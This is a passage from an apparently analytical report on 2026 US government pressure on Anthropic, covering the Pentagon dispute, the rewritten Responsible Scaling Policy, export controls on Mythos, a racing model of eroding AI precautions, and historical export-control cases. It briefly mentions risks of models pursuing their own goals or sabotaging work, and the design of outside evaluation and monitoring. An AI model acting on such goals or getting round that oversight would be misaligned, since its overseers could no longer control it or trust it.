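Some costs take longer to appear. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also says the company "may experience material revenue losses" from the February measures and that export restrictions like those of June could return (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Companies selling shares list every risk they can think of, partly to avoid lawsuits, so these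 warnings are weak evidence that the losses will happen.

Anthropic's greater size does not necessarily make its next refusal safer either. If a boycott threatened, for illustration, a tenth of its sales, P would have been about $2 billion a year at the March run rate and would be about $8 billion at the October rate, while R would still be about $100 million for an agreement of the same size. Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. Its cash would cover a bad year, but after a lasting loss of customers it would still be paying for the computers it had ordered to serve them.

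## Whether developers kept their safety commitments

A developer that could lose billions of dollars by refusing a government has a reason to give way, and critics of the Pentagon's measures fear that this pressure will make developers less careful. A developer could weaken its safety commitments, or keep them and lose the work to a rival with fewer limits. Employees and companies could also stop speaking openly about risk, and developers could tell the government less about their models.

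Timing alone is weak evidence that government pressure caused a developer to change its policy, because so much happened in 2026 that almost any change came around the time of some threat. Better evidence would be an official demand about a particular commitment followed by a matching concession, or documents showing what the developer had planned before the threat.

### How a race erodes precautions

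*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of why competitors might neglect safety even if none of them wants a disaster. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

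A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But its AI is now more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

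s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if the result exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce precautions. A larger μ increases them, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little. With four teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. A fifth team raises it to 60 percent.

If every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader's level of precaution is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions. Real leads are short. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

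### Adding a buyer that rewards fewer limits

The model of Armstrong and colleagues has no customers, but it is easy to add one. Suppose a government pays b to any developer that gives up all its precautions, and proportionally less to one that gives up some of them, whoever wins the race. Cutting precautions by ε now brings in a further bε, and the equilibrium without information becomes

s = (μ/e) × (1/n − b)

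For four developers, with e = 1 and μ = 2 as before, the results are:

| Payment b, as a share of the value of winning safely | Precautions s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 70% |
| 25% | 0 | 100% |

A small payment has a large effect because each developer expects to win a quarter of the time and counts the added danger only in those cases. A government could also speed up a careless developer by giving it contracts, since the money buys computing power, which raises c.

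This mostly does not apply to the Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause, because dropping a limit on use mostly does not reduce s. In the model, s represents precautions that slow development, such as longer testing. A contract term against mass surveillance does not slow training, so a developer that drops it gets no further ahead. Hegseth's instruction to put new AI models into service within 30 days of their release fits the model better, because it rewards speed directly.

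The model also leaves out factors that could reduce the risk. Its race ends with the first powerful AI, so nobody can learn from a smaller accident. By contrast, Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The model has no laws, and no customers who pay more for a reliable product. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including equal enmity between all teams, and suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than the equilibrium predicts.

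### Google and Project Maven

Google's experience shows that a developer can abandon a promise without any public threat from the state. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned in protest. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

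Google removed both pledges in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead AI development. Google may also have wanted defense contracts, but it did not give that as a reason. The episode is stronger evidence that companies can easily drop voluntary pledges than that government pressure makes them do so.

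Google's withdrawal did not stop Maven either. Other contractors continued the work, eventually with the help of Anthropic's own model.

### What Anthropic conceded to the Pentagon

Anthropic's military terms are the clearest sign of a developer softening its promises under direct pressure. The Pentagon demanded an end to all restrictions on use and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, so the evidence for a connection doesn't depend on timing.

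Hegseth's threats do not seem to have produced that concession. When he met Amodei on February 24, the two sides were discussing only autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Anthropic had therefore probably made its offer earlier, as a supplier trying to keep a customer. It had also loosened its terms for some agencies before any dispute arose. Some of the restrictions suited the general public better than an intelligence agency, so dropping them was not necessarily careless.

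Anthropic kept its last two limits after both the threats and the exclusion. It may have been willing to change their wording, since the parties kept exchanging drafts. But it did not accept the Pentagon's clause, even when it expected refusal to cost far more than the contract was worth.

### The rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy

On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for preventing catastrophic harm from its models. Since 2023 the policy had required stronger safeguards for more capable models. If a model could help make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

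The new version dropped the promise to pause. It also turned some future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. One of these requirements was security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Some reporters connected the change with the ultimatum. Gizmodo found it "hard not to read the change in that light", although Anthropic had told the Wall Street Journal that the two were unrelated. Duffy and Eadicicco report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that a source familiar with the matter also called them "separate and unrelated".

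Anthropic had an interest in denying that the Pentagon's demand led to the policy rewrite, but other evidence supports the denial. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he had been pushing for it for about a year, which would mean he started months before the Pentagon made its demand. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he takes significant responsibility for the change and defends it at length. The content of the change also fits poorly with a concession to Hegseth, who wanted Claude without limits on lawful use. A promise to pause training did not restrict that use.

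Anthropic's progress toward its policy's next thresholds may explain the timing better. On February 10 the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the next threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had done so. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to show in detail how it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one.

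Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no single company could easily meet the highest requirements. Its main argument, which resembles the racing model, is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, less careful ones take the lead and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

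The political climate is a different form of state influence from Hegseth's threats. If the federal government had imposed the same safeguards on every developer, Anthropic would have had less to lose by keeping its promise. Karnofsky gives this less weight, writing that the poor prospects for regulation were already known and that he mainly wanted to correct flaws in the policy's design.

One flaw in the old policy was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund accept this argument. They also point out that a footnote had long allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. The promise to pause was therefore weaker than many readers thought, and Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

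The promise still had some value. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to certain jailbreaks without a policy very similar to the old one, because the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities. A public standard gave those departments a common deadline. The new policy keeps some of that pressure by publishing a list of safety goals, but Anthropic calls the goals nonbinding and grades its own progress.

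In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it made the revision openly. But it withdrew the promise to pause just as keeping it was becoming harder, which is when such a promise matters most. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

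Anthropic's later revisions, made while it was suing the government, did not all move in the same direction. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

### Whether a less restrictive rival took over

Government pressure can reduce safety by replacing a supplier only if the work moves and the new supplier permits something harmful that the old one prevented. The first condition has been met, because the Pentagon has moved most of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

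Officials had also made clear that they preferred suppliers with fewer limits. In January, Hegseth announced the addition of xAI's Grok while attacking models that "won't allow you to fight wars". A person quoted in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026) said he meant Anthropic in particular. By mid-February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their Pentagon work, according to *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that xAI reached a deal for classified systems in the week of the ultimatum, ending Anthropic's exclusive position there.

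The evidence on the second part is mixed. OpenAI's amended terms on surveillance are about as strict as Anthropic's, and OpenAI can monitor its models in use. The terms that xAI accepted for classified work are not public. Replacing Claude Gov removed a contractual promise and perhaps some caution that had been trained into the model, but it did not remove any technical barrier.

Comparing how the old and new models handle the same military requests would provide better evidence. The Pentagon could run that comparison but has not published one.

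### Whether employees and companies still speak openly

People who decide not to speak rarely say so, which makes their silence hard to measure. An anonymous survey of AI researchers before and after the dispute would help, as would records of companies cancelling publications or telling employees not to sign statements, but neither has appeared.

In late February, several hundred Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the same uses of AI that Anthropic had refused. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon because she thought it should have deliberated longer about surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

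Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the measures against Anthropic threatened to "chill open deliberation". Trade associations wrote that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. The court held that the measures would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, which the government did not dispute. This legal test concerns how people could be expected to react, so the judge did not have to determine how many had stopped speaking.

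The employees who signed the brief had evidently not been silenced. But they may be unusual, since an engineer whose skills every developer wants risks less by signing than a junior employee or someone on a work visa. A company with large federal contracts has even more to lose, and is probably safer complaining through a trade association than under its own name.

In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). One OpenAI signatory, Leo Gao, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear reaction. The request is strong evidence that people at these companies are not silent about AI risk in general. It is weaker evidence that they speak openly about military uses, because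 asking the government to slow the whole industry is less likely to offend the Pentagon than criticizing its plans for a model.

### Whether developers tell the government less

Anthropic briefed officials early on Mythos, even though it had sued the government about a month before. It then gave government partners access and committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. Amodei and White House officials discussed further cooperation on April 17. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pressure made developers secretive, since they would then brief officials later, submit fewer models for testing and report fewer weaknesses.

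After the June export controls, Anthropic also promised to share more, but this is weaker evidence that it was willing to, because it wanted its models back. A company under threat may report everything its agreement lists and volunteer little else.

Developers also have a new reason to publish less. When the appeals court in Washington treated training as a form of manipulation, it relied partly on Anthropic's public account of how it gives Claude values. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably advise saying less about how it trains its models. Nobody has yet shown that a developer has followed such advice, and Anthropic gave outsiders much more access within weeks of the ruling.

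### Outside evaluators and a delayed model

In September Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic and called on other developers to do the same. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

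This access matters because testing a finished model reveals only part of the risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator inside the company can also check whether the company's monitoring covers every model employees use. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does this kind of work, but the breach supports the argument.

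*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Comparing METR to a bank regulator is generous, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. But evaluators who can publish their findings can still embarrass a company that breaks its promises.

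Some of the pressure for this access came from the government. Anthropic's announcement cited both Amodei's pledge and the White House Accord, in which companies had promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei made his pledge about two weeks before the accord, so the accord does not fully explain it, though the two may have reinforced each other.

OpenAI's response was more modest. On September 12 Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge, and on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. If he is right, OpenAI softened a safety promise within about two months, while the White House was asking developers for more outside scrutiny.

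On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

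These decisions are evidence against the idea that Anthropic had become generally less careful. In the racing model, a developer with a short lead should not give up six weeks unless its rivals do too. Anthropic did so nine months after dropping its promise to pause, partly to improve the kind of security that it had reclassified as a recommendation. On this occasion, at least, it was more cautious than its weakened commitments required.

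But the delay was voluntary, and the company could choose differently next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar point in September about earlier, temporary changes to Anthropic's pace. He told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and needed companies to use the extra time to build serious preventive controls.

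### Whether pressure over military use affects training and testing

The Pentagon's demand had little to do with Anthropic's work on catastrophic risk. The demand concerned what customers may do with a finished model, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers dangers such as biological weapons, sabotage by an AI system, and AI that rapidly speeds up AI research. Abiri observes that even Claude's constitution played no role in the confrontation, because the disputed limits were in a contract.

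Testing continued during the lawsuit. In May, METR (2026) published an outside review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered the danger that its models could automate AI research. METR later updated the review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Government contracts brought in so little of Anthropic's revenue that losing the Pentagon's business did not threaten the budget for such work, though a secondary boycott that lasted for years might have.

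Pressure over how models are used can still affect how they are trained if the buyer objects to refusals as well as contract terms, as GSA did in its abandoned March draft. The appeals court's reasoning has a similar effect, because a supplier can now reduce its risk of exclusion by training its government models to refuse less. Checking whether any supplier has done this would require comparing refusals across successive government models, which few people outside the agencies can use.

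The June export controls directly interrupted safety work by keeping Anthropic's foreign employees away from the model whose safeguards the company was repairing. Officials had justified the controls as a precaution.

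## How restricting a developer's markets can harm national AI policy

The US government wants American companies to lead in AI and its own agencies to have the best models. Critics of the measures against Anthropic argue that these undermine both aims. If the government excludes a leading developer or stops it from selling abroad, agencies may lose a strong model, and foreign customers may turn to suppliers that US officials cannot cut off. Other companies may decide that government work is too risky, and investors may want a higher return to fund the next model. The industry would then have less money to stay ahead, and agencies would eventually have worse models to choose from.

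Most of this is prediction. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic mainly hurt American agencies and contractors, while the June export controls alarmed foreign customers.

### Agencies that dropped Claude and then wanted Mythos

The State Department's internal chatbot got worse within days of the president's February order. The department switched the chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to an internal document described by Defense One (2026). GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. Employees who used custom tools running on Claude had to move them by March 6.

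FedScoop reported that NASA and the International Trade Administration had also stopped using Anthropic's products or planned to. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* correctly called the State Department's replacement outdated, but OpenAI already sold much newer models. The department therefore lost more from switching hastily than from a lack of good American alternatives. With a few months to switch, it could probably have avoided most of the damage.

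Mythos was harder to replace. By mid-April, seven weeks after the president's order, the White House was discussing with Anthropic how agencies could use Mythos Preview, the first version of the model. Even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Three days later, Axios reported that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was already using Mythos Preview. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

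The NSA had good reason to make an exception for itself, because an agency that finds vulnerabilities in classified systems can fix them before a foreign intelligence service uses them. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on June 11 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the general who heads the NSA. The agency declined to comment, but a US official confirmed that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

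The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, waited longer. It was not among the more than 40 companies and organizations testing Mythos in April, Axios reported. In June, agencies still wanted the model but lacked instructions from the White House (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). By July 7, CISA was reportedly using Mythos to scan government code for flaws (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*).

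The president's order explains at most part of the delay. Anthropic chose the first users itself, the administration had spent a year cutting CISA's capacity, and Judge Lin had blocked the order in March. But a cautious official who had just watched the White House try to ban a supplier would want explicit permission before signing up with that company again.

Then, in late June, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Of the harms that critics predicted, the harm to agencies has the best evidence. It was smaller than it would have been under a strict ban because officials kept making exceptions for the model they most wanted.

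### What foreign governments did after the shutdown

Foreign politicians reacted to the June controls within days. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, Birchall (2026) reported that Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, called an American cutoff a possibility that "almost nobody took seriously until this weekend". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the order as a step toward making such cutoffs normal. The European AI Forum demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it depends on.

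Older plans can be mistaken for responses to the shutdown. The European Commission published its technological sovereignty package on June 3, nine days before the order. The package aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years, but the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Business Today (2026) presented the Indian government's backing of 12 AI projects as a reaction to the ban, but Outlook Business reported that the government had selected the 12 companies earlier in the year.

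| Place | Under way before June 12 | Announced or proposed afterwards | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Sovereignty package with a €422 billion target | Calls for joint investment and a summit | None documented |
| India | National AI program of 2024, 12 model builders selected | A private proposal for a fund of about $5 billion a year, an official review of gaps in AI strategy | IT ministry tests critical code with other models |
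| Japan | Access to Mythos for the government and some banks | Suggestions of turning to OpenAI for cyber defense | Government trial of Japanese models, with Claude still in the comparison |
| South Korea | State-backed competition to build Korean-language models | Calls from developers for self-reliance | None documented |

The most concrete change is in India. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said India had learned to test critical code with other models that were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". He also said India was still seeking access to Mythos itself, which only the original Glasswing partners had in early July. India was therefore building a fallback because it could not get Mythos, and would have preferred to remain a customer.

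The larger Indian figures are proposals. Mohandas Pai, a technology investor, called for the fund of about $5 billion a year, but nobody had introduced legislation to create it. The government's existing program, approved in March 2024, has a total budget of about $1.25 billion. Free Press Journal reported that the government had asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. That review could lead to a bigger program.

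The order appeared to threaten one large deal. The day before, Tata Consultancy Services had announced that it would train 50,000 employees on Claude and set up a dedicated Anthropic unit. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* described the deal as in limbo rather than cancelled. American officials tried to limit the damage by telling India that they would not abruptly deny it access, according to reports collected in OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026).

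Japan had more to lose than most countries, since its government and some of its banks had gained access to Mythos only about a week before the order, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Its trial of domestic models is weak evidence of a backlash. In *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, Japan's Digital Agency justifies the trial by the need for models suited to Japanese vocabulary and culture. According to eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026), the agency was preparing in August to compare the domestic models with Claude and Amazon's Nova, so it had evidently not ruled out American suppliers.

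The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European experts disagreed about whether their countries should try to replace American models. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own. Jonas Geiping warned that Europe lacks the large data centers and electricity it would need. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, backed by data center investments and credible trade threats. If governments follow Röttger, American developers could keep the European market, but on terms under which another cutoff would hurt the United States more.

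Businesses had mixed priorities as well. In a survey that Birchall cites, 46 percent of British organizations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43 percent of respondents still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty. The cloud company UpCloud told her that its conversations with customers had changed, and that the shutdown was only part of the reason. UpCloud sells an alternative to American cloud services, so signed contracts would be stronger evidence than its impression.

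AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that the short-term harm to Europe was probably modest, because most work does not need the best model. It also points out that European governments have not yet built American models deeply into their administration. That limited the disruption in June, but it should worry American developers, because governments can choose another supplier far more easily before they depend on American models than after.

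Customers who leave may stay away. Gupta reports that Indian companies that switched to another model would need new performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification before they could return. An 18-day interruption could therefore cost a supplier years of sales, but only to the companies that switched, and no one has published a count of them.

### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese developers of open-weight models were best placed to gain, because no government can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. Z.ai, one of these developers, immediately posted that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Z.ai's shares rose more than 30 percent on the Monday after the order. But Z.ai had also just released a new model, GLM-5.2, and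 its shares had gained more than 800 percent since January, so it is unclear how much of Monday's rise was due to the order.

Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, in February, four months before the export controls (Cheng, *China's cheap AI flood*, 2026). The controls therefore cannot have started the trend, though they may have strengthened it. By mid-July, Chinese models held the platform's top five places, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), and Minevich's *The AI 'death zone' is here* (2026) put their share of its traffic above 60 percent.

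Cheng attributes the shift mainly to price. In June, DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) of output from its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable 5. Chinese developers can charge so little partly because their parent companies use the models to attract customers to their cloud services, and partly because state backing means they don't need quick profits.

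Such a price gap also makes token counts a poor measure of commercial success. If Chinese models produced 60 percent of a platform's output at DeepSeek's price and Fable 5 produced the rest, customers would still spend about 90 percent of their money on Fable 5. This example exaggerates the effect, because many American models cost much less than Fable 5, but token counts still understate American models' share of spending. OpenRouter's users are also disproportionately cost-conscious independent developers and small companies.

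Spending data show a much smaller movement. The payments company Ramp found that 6.1 percent of its customers that bought AI paid for platforms serving open and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5 percent in January. Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5 percent in July, the month after the shutdown, which was the largest gain of any supplier (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). This is strong evidence against a general flight from Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about buyers outside the United States, because Ramp's figures mainly cover American businesses, which had less reason to fear a rule about foreigners.

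Some customers did move particular jobs to Chinese models. In August Thomson Reuters said it had replaced Claude for document review with a model it built on Alibaba's Qwen. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, built a new model on Moonshot's Kimi K3 after years of customizing American ones. Neither company's explanation depends on export controls. Thomson Reuters cited cost and the results of specializing an open model, and Harvey said its model beat Fable 5 on complex legal tasks.

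Chinese models were also improving. Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. About ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled Fable and GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks. A customer who wanted a cheap, capable model that nobody could withdraw would have had a reason to consider Kimi K3 even if Lutnick had never written to Anthropic.

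The order still made reliability a selling point for Chinese developers. Niels Provos, who led security teams at Google and Stripe, said in Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* that the policy was encouraging companies worldwide to use Chinese models while undermining the American industry. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, called it "a gift to China" to ban Fable while selling China the chips to build its own version. His complaint is partly about the chip sales, which help Chinese developers whether or not foreigners can use Claude.

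Open-weight models may not remain a reliable alternative either. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned Europeans not to count on commercial companies continuing to release them. A downloaded model keeps working, but it quickly becomes outdated, and its user has no right to the next version.

### Whether companies and investors stay away

Anthropic's exclusion could also make other companies reluctant to sell to the government. Since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy commercial technology where they can, largely on the terms that ordinary customers accept. This saves agencies the time and expense of developing their own products. TechNet and three other trade associations told the appeals court in Washington that this system depends on stable rules. They argued that if a dispute over standard terms can end in a supply-chain risk designation, technology companies "will rationally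 recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk.

Companies do have an incentive to withdraw, particularly those that earn little from agencies and much more from other customers. But the largest developers have not withdrawn. OpenAI, Google and xAI all took on Pentagon work, and Anthropic kept engineers at the NSA while suing the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. Smaller suppliers may have decided differently, since they have fewer lawyers and less influence, but the associations named no company that had left the market. GSA's retreat from its March clause indirectly supports the associations' argument, since officials had less reason to back down if they expected suppliers to sign anyway.

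The June controls showed investors that an official could stop sales of a developer's best product in an afternoon. Fortune (2026) expected Anthropic's investors to be relieved when the controls ended, but still considered American AI policy a mess. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* also mentions proposals for the government to take equity stakes in the developers.

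Anthropic's foreign sales help pay for its computing commitments, which include $1.25 billion a month to xAI through 2029, according to AI Frontiers. Its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year, and India was reportedly its second-largest market. Losing those customers permanently would leave much less money for training.

Investors do not seem to have expected that. Anthropic raised its $65 billion after the Pentagon excluded it, and still filed to sell shares after the export controls. DeepSeek was seeking about $7.4 billion in August, roughly a ninth as much. Political risk may have lowered the price investors were willing to pay, but it did not stop them from investing.

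### Encryption in the 1990s

Two older disputes show what can happen when export restrictions last for years. Until 1996 the United States treated most strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could readily export ordinary programs only if the programs used short keys, typically 40 bits long, which an attacker could find by trying about a trillion possibilities. Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the 40-bit version in eight days, using computers at several research centers.

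Officials supported the controls because strong encryption would make it harder for American intelligence to read foreign communications. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer company chief executives, estimated that the controls could cost American companies $30 billion to $60 billion a year by 2000. But a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in 1996, found that the effect on American market shares in general-purpose software was probably negligible. It also acknowledged that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving their products' security.

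The number of foreign encryption suppliers grew. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in June 1999, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. The German company Brokat succeeded by selling strong encryption to banks whose customers had export versions of browsers, which had weak encryption.

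Hoffman's figures count products, not sales, so they do not show how much revenue was lost. American companies still dominated the world software market when the Clinton administration dropped most of the controls in January 2000. The damage fell mainly on specialist security companies and stayed well below the industry's forecasts, possibly because buyers rarely chose products such as word processors for their encryption.

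The controls continued to weaken security after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to fall back on weak export-grade keys, 15 years after companies stopped needing them. Some of the vulnerable websites belonged to the US government.

### Commercial satellites after 1999

The satellite case began with a real leak. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed in 1996, engineers from American satellite companies helped investigate without the necessary license. Members of Congress feared that China had learned things it could use in missiles. In March 1999, Congress moved commercial communications satellites to the munitions list, which put the State Department in charge of licensing them. American manufacturers then faced stricter licensing for sales to friendly countries as well as to China, and even for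 technical discussions with customers.

The most quoted figures come from Ryan Zelnio, who wrote in The Space Review in 2006 that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing averaged 83 percent before the change and 50 percent after it. The share held by the French manufacturer Alcatel rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to more than 20 percent in 2004. Alcatel had developed a satellite that it advertised as free of controlled American parts and could launch on cheap Chinese rockets.

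The fall of 33 percentage points is large, but it is hard to attribute to the law because the market was changing at the same time. In the late 1990s American companies were building large satellite constellations for telephone services such as Iridium and Globalstar, which went bankrupt soon afterwards. Telecommunications investment collapsed after 2000, and European manufacturers merged into stronger competitors. Operators also order only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of contracts can change market shares considerably.

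In a later Commerce Department survey, companies estimated that export controls had cost them between $988 million and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012, or about $250 million to $500 million a year. The companies had an interest in looser rules, but even their estimates are fairly small for an industry that earned several billion dollars a year from building satellites. The controls probably caused only part of the decline that Zelnio measured, although they were blamed for all of it.

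Independence from American export controls was also harder to achieve than the French advertising suggested. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, dropped its line of supposedly unrestricted satellites in 2013 after it emerged that some of their American components had needed export licenses all along. A European AI developer that trains its models on American chips could similarly discover that it is still subject to American controls.

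In 2012 the Pentagon and the State Department concluded that most commercial communications satellites could leave the munitions list without harming national security. Officials could not make the change alone because Congress had set the old category by statute. The change took effect in late 2014, more than 15 years after Congress had imposed the restriction. Lutnick's letter was a cruder tool, but it was easier to reverse, and he withdrew it in less than three weeks.

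### When a restriction is worth the lost sales

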